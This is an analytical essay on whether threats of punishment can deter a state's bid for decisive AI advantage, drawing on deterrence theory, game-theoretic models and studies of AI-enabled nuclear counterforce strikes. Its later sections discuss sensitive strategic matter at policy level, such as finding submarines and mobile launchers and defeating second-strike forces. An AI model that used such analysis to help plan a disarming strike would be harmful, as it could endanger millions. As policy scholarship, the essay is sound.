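# Why threats of punishment weaken once a rival gains decisive AI advantage

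## What does a threat of punishment need in order to work?

A state that fears a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can threaten to punish the rival for it. Suppose the Chinese government tells the American government that if the United States builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate other countries, China will cut off trade, press its partners to do the same and, if its own survival is at stake, respond with nuclear weapons. (The roles could be reversed.) For the threat to stop them, American leaders have to believe that after the United States had won, China could still carry out the threat, would choose to do so, and would cause damage that outweighed the gain. But the project's success might itself take away China's means of punishing the United States.

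Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all strategically important tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that military planners would care about it because a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly develop better missile defences, drones or cyberweapons. They put more weight, though, on the general ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else.

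A bid is a state's attempt to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate its rivals. In principle, a state could reach superintelligence first without trying to dominate anyone, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that its rivals would count on this. In their example, American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and so build their own successors. Rivals fear that this would end in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder has a negligible chance of failing against any of them.

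In his *Introduction* to a 2021 volume on deterrence, the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman describes it as A persuading B not to take a step by convincing B that the likely costs exceed the expected gains. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Deterrence by punishment threatens costs that would leave the actor worse off even if the act succeeded, such as economic sanctions on an aggressor that has already taken the territory it wanted.

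### Sabotage before success

The best-known proposal for deterring bids for AI dominance relies mainly on denial. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They argued that no superpower would accept a rival turning a lead in AI into dominance, and that capable states would deter such attempts by threatening to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. They called the resulting regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being ruined itself. The likeness is loose because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, MAIM rests on preemption rather than retaliation.

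MAIM's escalation ladder starts with covert sabotage, rises to overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and near the top includes wider hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of advanced AI altogether, pointed out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that these wider attacks are punishment rather than denial.

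The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observed that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has wrecked. A state might as well race, since sabotage would leave it roughly where obedience would have. MIRI adds that sabotage would probably delay a project without guaranteeing its failure. Punishment that reaches beyond the AI programme gives the racing state more to lose, though MIRI warns that it also brings a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even the threat of sabotage burdens a determined racer, because it has to divert spending from research to protecting its data centres.

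The punisher would carry out punishment of this kind while it still had its weapons and trading partners. If it instead threatens to punish a rival after the rival's bid succeeds, it may no longer have them by then.

### Seven conditions

MIRI tested MAIM against its own checklist of seven conditions for successful deterrence, which can be applied to any deterrent threat. The left column of the table below paraphrases the conditions, and the right column applies them to punishment that comes only after a rival's bid for decisive AI advantage has succeeded.

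| Condition | Could a successful bid destroy it? |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | No |
| The deterrer can monitor the red line | In part: a winner might hide its AI systems, but would find it harder to hide its dominance |
| The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly | No: it does this beforehand |
| The deterrer's capability is credible | Yes: the winner might disarm the punisher or block its weapons |
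| The deterrer's will is credible | Yes: the winner might threaten worse in return, or offer a reward for restraint |
| The threat's potency exceeds the potential net gains | Yes: the winner might absorb the harm, and the prize is very large |
| The deterred state responds to costs and benefits | No: it makes its choice beforehand |

MIRI considers the red line to be MAIM's major flaw. A foreign government would have to detect an intelligence recursion from outside and respond before it finished, which might take very little time. Progress toward the recursion is also gradual, so a rival could advance without ever giving an obvious occasion for an attack. Punishment after the event avoids much of this difficulty because the punisher can wait until the winner begins to use its power over other states, which is far easier to see than a change in how a laboratory does its research. But capability,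 will and potency must then all outlast the winner's success.

The bidding state, however, decides earlier and must rely on a forecast. Freedman stresses that a threat's effect depends on the target's perception as much as on the deterrer's intent. A government convinced that superintelligence will make it invulnerable would ignore a threat even if the missiles would get through. Conversely, a government might hold back for fear of retaliation that its new weapons would have stopped.

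### What survives the act

Capability, in MIRI's definition, is the technical means to carry out the threat. Nuclear strategists worked out in the 1950s that those means must also survive an enemy's attack. Even a large bomber fleet can't retaliate if it is destroyed on the runway. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter challenged the widespread belief that two nuclear-armed states deter each other automatically. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. Strategists call nuclear forces that can do this a second-strike capability.

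Wohlstetter took his example from the commentator Richard Rovere, who imagined that the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, while the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought Soviet aggression would still be insane, but he assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter supposed that the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that would survive unless they were inside the bomb crater, and estimated each bomber's chance of surviving the attack on it at about one in a million.

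Ten thousand missiles divided among ten sites is a thousand for each bomber. If each missile had only a 1.4% chance of destroying its target, independently of the others, the bomber's chance of escaping all thousand would be 0.986^1,000, or slightly under one in a million.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear, and surviving the attack is only one of them. The force must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. Once it has survived an attack, someone must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must then reach enemy territory, penetrate its active defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. Failure at any hurdle defeats the force, so the chances of clearing each one multiply. A weapon with a four-in-five chance at each of the five wartime hurdles would complete its mission about one time in three. An enemy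 can therefore greatly weaken the threat by making several hurdles somewhat harder, even if none becomes impassable. MIRI gives the example of an AI breakthrough that might yield a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal, which could defeat the force before it launched any missiles.

None of this settles whether a country could still strike back against a rival with superintelligence. Wohlstetter himself thought deterrence in the 1960s was difficult but feasible, and Freedman records that second-strike forces eventually prevailed over first-strike forces, largely because missile-carrying submarines are hard to destroy. Freedman also notes that an attacker would need great confidence to rely on killing the enemy's leadership to prevent retaliation.

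Wohlstetter argued during the Cold War that uncertainty alone will not necessarily deter an attack. The defender's ignorance does not restrain the attacker, which can study the defences at every hurdle and strike when it knows most. A state with much better AI than its rivals might reduce its own uncertainty further while theirs grew.

The same test applies to punishments that don't use warheads. China's embargo in the opening case would work only if its partners still wanted to join after the American success and the American economy still needed what the embargo cut off. The volume of trade when the threat is made is a poor guide to either condition.

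### The will to punish and the size of the prize

Will, as MIRI uses the term, is the resolve to carry out a threat even if the deterrer would suffer for it. NATO faced doubts about American will for decades. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend Western Europe, but Freedman recounts that once the Soviet Union could reply in kind, people doubted whether an American president would really risk American cities for European ones. A state whose rival has just won the AI race would face a harder choice, because punishment might not take the superintelligence away and the winner might be able to hit back harder than before.

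An answer to this doubt also comes from the Cold War. Freedman describes how attention shifted from the credibility of particular threats to the residual risk that somebody would fire in the heat of battle, whatever the leaders on both sides wanted. Strategists called this "existential deterrence", because it required only that usable nuclear weapons exist. On this view, China could deter the United States without proving that it would retaliate. As long as China had usable weapons, American leaders would have trouble feeling sure that it would not.

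Potency is the size of the threatened cost as the deterred state sees it, set against what the state expects to gain. A little algebra makes the relation plain. Let G be the value of a successful bid to the state, compared with holding back. Let C be the harm that punishment would do, and q the probability, in the state's own estimate, that punishment would follow success. Leaving aside the cost of the attempt and any special dislike of risk, the threat deters when

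q × C > G.

Suppose a state would gain 100 units (G) from a successful bid for decisive AI advantage and suffer 400 units of harm (C) if punished. It will hold back if it thinks the probability of punishment (q) is more than 25%. If success lets it halve the harm to 200, the required probability rises to 50%. Once the harm falls below 100, even certain punishment is not enough to deter it. A successful bid can lower both q and C, because the winner can disarm or divide the punishers and make its own cities and economy harder to hurt.

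G depends heavily on what the state expects to happen if it holds back. Wohlstetter called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks". He noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and he thought its leaders might rationally strike first if they came to see waiting as more dangerous. In the race for superintelligence, a state that holds back might end up under the control of one that did not. MIRI observes that *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the stakes as total, with permanent security on one side and subjugation or destruction on the other, and doubts that the threat of sabotage could outweigh them.

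Past cases of conventional deterrence give some support to that worry. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018) examined 39 American attempts since 1945 to deter attacks on other countries, along with four detailed case studies. It concluded that the aggressor's motivation is the first and in some ways decisive variable, and that an intensely motivated aggressor can be impossible to deter. Aggressors also seemed to act more often from desperation over their security or status than from opportunism. These conflicts were over territory, not superintelligence, so the parallel is only suggestive, but it implies that a threat of punishment would be weakest against a government that believes its rival is about to win. The study therefore advises pairing threats with steps that ease the other side's fears, which in the terms used above means lowering G as well as raising C.

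Leaders do not always choose the option with the highest expected value. MIRI notes that states are often averse to risk, and that a government might give up a project that sabotage would probably ruin, even if the expected value favoured going ahead. The same caution could make a threat of punishment more effective, since a president may give a small chance of losing several cities more weight than its expected value would justify. MIRI does not rely on this caution, because fear of a rival's victory can push the same leaders to take gambles they would otherwise refuse.

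## Why might success in the AI race put the winner beyond punishment?

The argument that winning would defeat the threat of punishment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that reaches superintelligence well ahead of its rivals gains a decisive strategic advantage over them.
2. That advantage takes away the rivals' means of punishing the winner, or their will to do it.
3. The state's leaders foresee this when they decide whether to bid.
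4. The threat of punishment after success therefore does not deter them.

People who want their country to race often state as fact that winning would bring a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the usual reasoning for this claim in *Against racing to AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, would automate most or all labour. Large groups of AGI systems would then speed up economic growth and technological progress, and the resulting lead in wealth and technology would bring military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves oppose racing, and they doubt that winning would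 let one country dominate the rest completely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, treats turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge from keeping the lead, and leaves open how the United States might do it.

Punishment fails if the winner removes either the rival's ability to punish or its willingness to do so. A country with working missiles may not launch them if the only result would be its own destruction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an extreme case, in which humans face a superintelligent AI so strong that punishing it is never rational. That result follows from the AI's assumed initial strength, and two nuclear-armed states may be much less unequal. Humans in the model also do better when they can move away, which a country can't do.

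Leaders may not foresee that success would put them beyond punishment. Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than spying on a rival's current work. He has in mind a Chinese government watching an American project, but the American government would face the same difficulty with its own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. A government that dismissed it would still fear retaliation, but it would also see little reason to pursue superintelligence.

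### Three routes past punishment

The winner might be able to block retaliation. It could use new sensors and weapons to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before launch or shoot down the missiles afterwards, and it could use a cyberattack to stop the launch order from getting through.

The winner might be able to withstand sanctions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect large numbers of capable AI agents to rival a skilled workforce, so that a country's economic power would depend on the quality of its AI systems and the number of chips it had to run them. A winner with good enough systems and enough chips might produce domestically much of what an embargo had cut off.

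The winner might also reorder alliances and institutions. Broad sanctions need many governments to join in, and the winner could offer them side payments, which are benefits given to a state for staying out. It could also change the international system itself. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchic because no authority stands above the states in it. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes a peaceful way that might change, in which an enforceable treaty creates a joint international AI project, with strong punishments for countries that defect, and gives whoever leads the project a decisive advantage. The winner would then control the punishments.

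Each route protects the winner from a different kind of punishment. In the opening case, the United States might still lose its foreign markets even if it could intercept every Chinese missile. If it only ended its dependence on those markets, Chinese missiles might still destroy its cities.

### A model of the decision to bid

The condition for deterrence given earlier, q × C > G, describes a state that is sure of winning. Real leaders would have to allow for failure as well. Let s be the chance that the bid succeeds, G the value of success compared with holding back, c the cost of the attempt and P the harm that punishment does. Punishment follows success with probability a and follows failure with probability b. The bid is worth making if

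sG − [sa + (1 − s)b]P − c > 0.

The expression in square brackets is the overall chance that the state is punished, whether its attempt succeeds or fails. If success is certain and the attempt costs nothing, the condition simplifies to G > aP, which is the earlier condition with the inequality reversed.

Take a prize of 100 units, a punishment of 200 and a cost of 5. If punishment is 90% likely whatever the outcome, the bid is worth 100s − 180 − 5, which is negative even when success is certain. The bid never pays. Now let success cut the chance of punishment to 10%, while a failed bid still brings it 90% of the time. The overall chance of punishment becomes 0.9 − 0.8s, and the value of the bid becomes

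100s − 200(0.9 − 0.8s) − 5 = 260s − 185.

This is positive once s exceeds about 0.71. The table gives the same calculation for these and some other values.

| Chance of punishment after success (a) | Chance of punishment after failure (b) | The bid pays if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | It never pays |
| 10% | 90% | 71% |
| 10% | 30% | 46% |
| 0% | 100% | 68% |
| 90% | 10% | It never pays |

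A threat to punish only failed bids can still deter a state that is unsure it will succeed. A government that puts its chance of success at 60% would expect to lose 29 units and would stay out, while one that puts it at 80% would expect to gain 23 and would go ahead.

Such a threat deters a state much less when its leaders are confident of success. If punishment is equally likely whether the bid succeeds or fails, ten more percentage points of confidence add 10 units to the bid's expected value. If success brings near-immunity, they add 26, because a more confident state expects both to win the prize more often and to escape punishment more often. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% and the leaders believe it is 80%. They go ahead expecting a gain of 23 units, but the real expected value is a loss of 55. If punishment were equally likely after success, the same mistake would do no harm,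 since they would stay out whether they believed the chance was 50% or 80%.

Such mistakes seem likely. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and current methods of assessing them are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was comfortably ahead.

A state can also benefit from hiding its project. It may avoid sabotage, which raises its chance of success, and if the project fails, its rivals may never learn that there was anything to punish. The third row of the table shows the effect of the second benefit alone. If concealment cuts the chance of punishment after failure from 90% to 30%, the confidence that the state needs falls from 71% to 46%.

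The last row describes a rival that overlooks most failed attempts and almost always punishes success. More confidence of success then makes the bid look worse, because the extra punishment outweighs the prize. This is the threat a government would most like to make against a bid for superintelligence, but the argument is that it could not carry it out.

The model treats P as fixed, although success would probably change both the chance of harm and its amount. Halving the damage that punishment does after success has the same effect on the expected value as halving a.

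### The "suicide region" and the missing second strike

The fourth row of the table, in which punishment always follows failure and never follows success, has a close parallel in nuclear strategy. With a = 0 and b = 1, the condition rearranges to

G > [c + (1 − s)P] / s.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) derives the same threshold, in different notation, for a nuclear first strike. The attacker wins the prize if it destroys the enemy's arsenal and suffers retaliation if it does not. The worse the retaliation, the larger the prize has to be to justify a strike. With the figures used above, an attacker with an 80% chance of disarming its enemy would need a prize worth more than 56 units, and one with a 50% chance would need more than 210.

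Tan argues that an AI race has no such restraint. In the model, two states compete to deploy AGI, and the first to do so (the leader) pays an investment cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, and yields a prize worth V. The other state (the follower) receives a share S of the prize and the leader keeps the rest. If the AGI is not aligned, it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

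Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys once leading is better than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and for any share below one half the state deploys when

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

D has dropped out, so the severity of the catastrophe has no effect on the choice between leading and following. If I is 5, D is 200, π is 80% and the follower gets nothing, each state will deploy for any prize above 6.25 units, although it would need a prize of 56.25 units to break even. Tan calls the range between those two figures the "suicide region", where each state deploys at an expected loss because it fears that the other will deploy first.

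The break-even figure is also the threshold for the nuclear first strike. The two cases differ because a state that held its fire in the Cold War standoff survived, while a state that holds back in Tan's race still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's AGI goes wrong and is dominated by that rival if the AGI works.

From this Tan concludes that an AI race has "no credible threat of a second strike". An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same case to general readers and calls mutually assured destruction "no longer a deterrent". The model can't establish this, because Tan builds it on the assumption that there is no second strike. The follower's share S could be anything from 0 to 1. Tan sets it close to zero, arguing that AGI would accelerate progress in every field from research to military capabilities and citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's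 book *Superintelligence* (2014). The paper's section on limitations discusses the number of players, the fixed effectiveness of safety research and the equal harm of catastrophe to both sides, but does not mention this assumption.

Other modellers leave open how much the loser keeps. In the race model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a state that wins safely gets 1 and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage and can be anything from 0 to 1. The loser gets nothing if W is 1, but keeps 70% of the winner's payoff if W is 0.3. Tan's formula also depends on the follower's share. The prize needed to trigger deployment doubles if that share rises from zero to a quarter, and it grows without limit as the share approaches a half.

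S measures the loser's share of the prize, but a country that receives none of it could still have its missiles. Suppose that after a successful deployment the loser can still punish the leader with probability a, doing harm P to the leader alone. With S at zero, the threshold rises from I/π to I/π + aP. In the example, a 50% chance of a punishment that does 200 units of harm raises it from 6.25 to 106.25. The new term does not cancel, because only the leader suffers the harm. Tan similarly shows that a financial penalty that falls only on a state deploying unsafe AGI raises the threshold.

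Setting a to zero is reasonable for a nuclear first strike, because a first strike counts as successful only if the enemy can't retaliate. But success in an AI race means having built the AI. The winner would still have to disarm the loser, and that might not work.

### Decisive and overwhelming advantage

A state that could be sure of disarming or defeating its rivals might still suffer heavy losses in doing so. Delaney therefore distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an overwhelming strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could prevail with negligible losses. He gives several reasons why a United States with a decisive advantage might still leave China alone. A confrontation would divert resources from an economy growing explosively because of AI, and it would sacrifice the gains from trade. If some of China's nuclear weapons survived, American cities would remain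 at risk.

In the model, a government that is 99% sure of winning can still be better off holding back if it sees a 60% chance of punishment after success. With the same prize, harm and cost as before, and a 90% chance of punishment after failure, its bid has an expected value of about −27 units. An overwhelming advantage would change this result, because punishment that barely affected the winner would not deter it.

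Delaney also writes that the normal mechanisms of international pressure would no longer apply to a state with a decisive advantage. That seems too strong by his own definitions, because a winner with trade or cities to lose is still open to some pressure. The claim is more convincing when applied to promises, which he is discussing when he makes it. The United States might try to reassure China by promising not to overthrow its government, but Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. If nobody can punish the winner, it can break its promises freely, and a rival that sees this has more reason to fear a bid for decisive advantage and to sabotage it early.

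Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of military power. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. It might come from, for example, a cyberweapon that could suddenly and completely destroy a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance. A state might achieve it by making the oceans transparent so that submarines could no longer hide, by locating every mobile missile launcher, or by building a missile defence that eliminated the enemy's ability to strike back.

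Subnuclear dominance and a strategic monopoly would leave the loser with very different threats. If the winner had only subnuclear dominance, China could still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an attempt to conquer it. The threat would be much less believable as a response to lost markets or a partner's defection, because carrying it out would invite China's own destruction. The winner might therefore take a great deal without giving China enough reason to launch. A strategic monopoly would remove the nuclear threat even against conquest, but the winner might still suffer from a break in trade, so the monopoly need not amount to an overwhelming advantage in Delaney's sense.

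### Is the argument true by definition?

A sceptic can object that the argument is circular. If "decisive" means "immune to punishment", a decisive advantage puts its holder beyond punishment by definition.

Some definitions of a decisive strategic advantage already imply that the winner can't be punished. Bostrom, who coined the term, defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. A state that dominates the whole world has nobody left to punish it. Pimpale prefers a narrower test, in which the state must have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to advance. He adds that a decisive advantage must remove at least one of the things a second strike needs: leaders able and willing to order it, surviving weapons, and harm that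 the attacker cares about. Otherwise, retaliation could deter a state from using its advantage, just as it deters a nuclear attack.

On that definition, the second premise is true whatever happens in AI, so the argument depends on the first, that it is possible to develop an AI technology that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents this premise as a thesis that needs its own analysis. Experts disagree about it. Rendall and colleagues report that some fear AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, that the political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such efforts, and that others think espionage would soon erode any lead.

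Delaney's definition avoids the circularity because a state could be certain to prevail and still suffer losses in doing so. The second premise is then an empirical claim that could be false.

The main weakness of this argument is that "decisive advantage" can change meaning between its premises. Someone might defend the first premise by pointing to drones and cyberweapons, which could plausibly give an AI leader subnuclear dominance, and then defend the second by imagining a state that rules the world. Both premises would sound right, but the conclusion would not follow. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats the belief that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage as one of the motives for racing. It argues that the same belief makes a race extremely dangerous, partly because it raises the risk of war between great powers. This argument holds for anyone who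 accepts the premise, so the paper does not need to prove it.

In the model, a state does not need immunity from punishment for the threat to fail. If the state is sure of success, the attempt costs 5 units, the prize is worth 100 and the punishment would do 200 units of harm, the attempt is worthwhile once the chance of punishment after success falls below 47.5%. If AI also let the state halve the harm, any chance below 95% would do. A modest degree of protection could thus be enough to defeat the threat. But the result depends heavily on the prize. If dominance were worth only 20 units, the chance of the full punishment would have to fall below 7.5%. An AI lead can therefore be judged by how far it would reduce the punishment the leader expects, compared with what the leader stands to gain, without deciding whether the lead is "decisive".

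Some people doubt that anyone can predict whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about this might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Pimpale is more hopeful. He expects an early superintelligence to develop the technologies that people already foresee before any that they don't, because the foreseen ones are easier. He also expects a state bent on dominance to use the first adequate means it finds, for fear that a competitor will catch up. As a precedent for such foresight, he cites H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some thirty years before anyone built one. If Pimpale is right, analysts can learn a good deal by studying how a country with much better AI might hunt submarines, find mobile launchers and intercept missiles.

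## Could an AI-leading state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used?

A counterforce strike targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Strategists call it a "splendid first strike" if it destroys all of those forces, leaving the victim unable to retaliate. If the United States led the world in AI, it could remove the nuclear threat in the opening case by disarming China this way, or by convincing Chinese leaders that it could.

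Nuclear states have worked hard to protect their weapons from a first strike. The United States keeps its weapons in underground silos, on submarines and at bomber bases, and Russia and China also mount missiles on large trucks. An attacker would have to destroy all of these at nearly the same time, because the rival could retaliate with any that survived.

These protections have been weaker in the past. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, recounts that for a brief period in the 1950s the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. In 1983, a secret American government study concluded that, under generous assumptions, new, more accurate missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The US Navy could also follow most Soviet missile submarines at the time. Pimpale thinks AI could again give a state the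 opportunity to disarm a rival.

### Why each part of an arsenal is hard to destroy

The victim may fire its nuclear weapons when sensors detect an incoming attack, before the attacker's warheads land. This is called launch on warning. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, satellites and radars have to detect it, leaders have to decide what to do, and the order has to reach the launch crews. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in about 10 minutes, which may be too little time for these steps.

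Launch on warning also risks war by mistake. In 1980 the American national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone President Carter about hundreds of incoming missiles when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. American officials have generally planned to wait for a confirmed nuclear explosion before firing land-based missiles. Russia and China have moved towards launch on warning in recent years.

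Silos stay in one place, and satellites can photograph them. But only a near-direct hit will destroy one, and silo missiles are among the quickest to fire.

In peacetime, Russia and China keep their missile-carrying trucks in garrisons at known locations, where a surprise attack could destroy them. Once a government raises its alert level and sends the trucks out, they become much harder to destroy because they can hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or beneath cloud.

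Missile submarines at sea are the hardest targets, a problem that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound, and a modern submarine makes very little noise in a vast and noisy ocean. Submarines have collided because neither crew detected the other. An attacker would need to find every submarine at the same moment, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

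### Sensors, accuracy and cost

Well before the current AI boom, people were arguing that technology erodes these protections. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press imagined an American surprise attack on Russia while its forces were at a low level of alert. According to Pimpale's summary, they counted 799 targets and calculated that the attack would need 2,890 warheads. They doubted that Russian leaders could take in the warning and respond in less than 15 minutes. Russia's defences were then in poor condition after the Soviet collapse, and Pimpale considers several of the assumptions optimistic.

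Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones were making submarines easier to find, and that greater accuracy would let an attacker destroy silos with much smaller warheads. Smaller warheads could also kill far fewer civilians. In a 1986 simulation of an attack on American silos with large warheads, fallout alone killed between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks accurate, very small warheads might reduce the toll to tens of thousands. Leaders might then be readier to consider a strike, though he does not claim that it would be more likely to succeed.

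In addition to this older argument, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that disarming strikes have stayed out of reach because the necessary satellites, missiles and defences cost too much, rather than because physics forbids them. It uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can overwhelm its rival's defences by building more missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the country building missiles, with weaker AI, still pays $1 million for each one, building more becomes a losing strategy.

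Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. He cites the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, 21% to 22% on administration, sales and legal work, and the remaining 31% to 51% on making and operating what they sell.

These figures support large savings, but not a tenfold cut. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by about half at one company and about 70% at the other. For a tenfold cut, the companies would also have to reduce production costs by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale replies that much of a component's price covers engineering and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.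 That makes further savings plausible. But he acknowledges that much manufacturing knowledge is unwritten and may be difficult to automate, and he calls mass production the central technical uncertainty.

### Two to five years

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. He assumes AI progress continues at roughly its recent pace and that either the United States or China is significantly ahead. By then AI automates most computer programming and almost all routine office work, but it need not be superintelligent. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead could acquire the means for a disarming strike in two to five years. His analysis is qualitative because governments keep secret much of the information a numerical one would need.

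He calls parts of the scenario speculative. AI may not learn to design hardware soon, since current systems often make mistakes about physical objects. A detector for neutrinos, the particles that a submarine's reactor gives off, would make submarines much easier to find, but nobody knows whether a small enough one is physically possible. He also considers attacks from orbit more speculative than attacks with existing types of missile.

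Finding submarines is the most doubtful of the steps he treats as necessary. His article suggests that satellites with radar and lasers could "expose submarines at scale", but in the longer study he writes that no country can now find all of another's submarines and that every method has limits. Clouds and sea ice block lasers, magnetic signals fade quickly with distance, and the ocean's own noise limits sonar. He proposes combining these methods with fleets of underwater drones and using AI to merge the data.

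Thomas Stefanick, in a 2025 analysis that both Pimpale and Winter-Levy cite, expects emerging technologies to help submarines hide more than they help others find them over the next 20 years. Pimpale agrees this may be right, but thinks a large AI lead could put one side many years ahead of the other.

The outcome would then depend on whether the attacker could build its new systems faster than the defender could respond. The table compares Pimpale's estimates for each side.

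| What the attacker builds | Time needed | How the defender could respond | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites to follow mobile launchers | Feasible with today's technology; the first American launch is due in 2028 | Netting over roads, decoy trucks | Weeks to months |
| A sensor network to find submarines | 2 to 4 years | New submarines | 5 to 7 years at best, even with very advanced AI |
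| Defences against a weakened retaliation | 3 to 5 years | More missiles and warheads | No estimate |

On land, the defender can respond much faster than the attacker can build. At sea, it could not replace its submarines in time, but it could change where they patrol. Winter-Levy adds that it could jam sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater as decoys. China and Russia keep their submarines close to home, where their own ships and sensors can help protect them. The defender could also build more warheads. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025.

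Preparing for the strike in Pimpale's scenario could warn the rival, a problem he partly recognises. The strike would be easiest without warning in peacetime, when only a few submarines are away from known positions. But he thinks the attacker would also need missile defences to stop the weapons that the strike misses, and it couldn't disguise large numbers of interceptors. A rival that saw them being built would probably disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea, which would make the strike harder.

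China would be especially hard to surprise in the opening case, because its leaders would already have threatened to punish an American bid and would have watched the United States pull ahead. Pimpale answers that an open build-up also has advantages, because the AI leader could improve its systems faster than its rival could counter them, and a rival that saw no hope of retaliating might give in without a war.

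Software gains might arrive with less warning. Winter-Levy points out that the United States could use AI to extract more from intelligence it already collects, and other governments might not notice. If that data already contained enough clues to find China's submarines, a dangerous opportunity could open quickly. Outsiders can't tell whether the data contains enough clues. Pimpale thinks no country can currently find all the submarines, which suggests that better software would not be enough without new sensors.

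### Thousands of steps and no rehearsal

James Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he describes such a strike as a chain of thousands of uncertain steps. Sensors, missiles, software and people would all have to perform as intended, and automating the people's tasks would add hardware and software that could fail. The operators of a national air traffic system, which is also complex, run it every day and can learn from their mistakes, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against a rival's real forces. Fearon does not see how AI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

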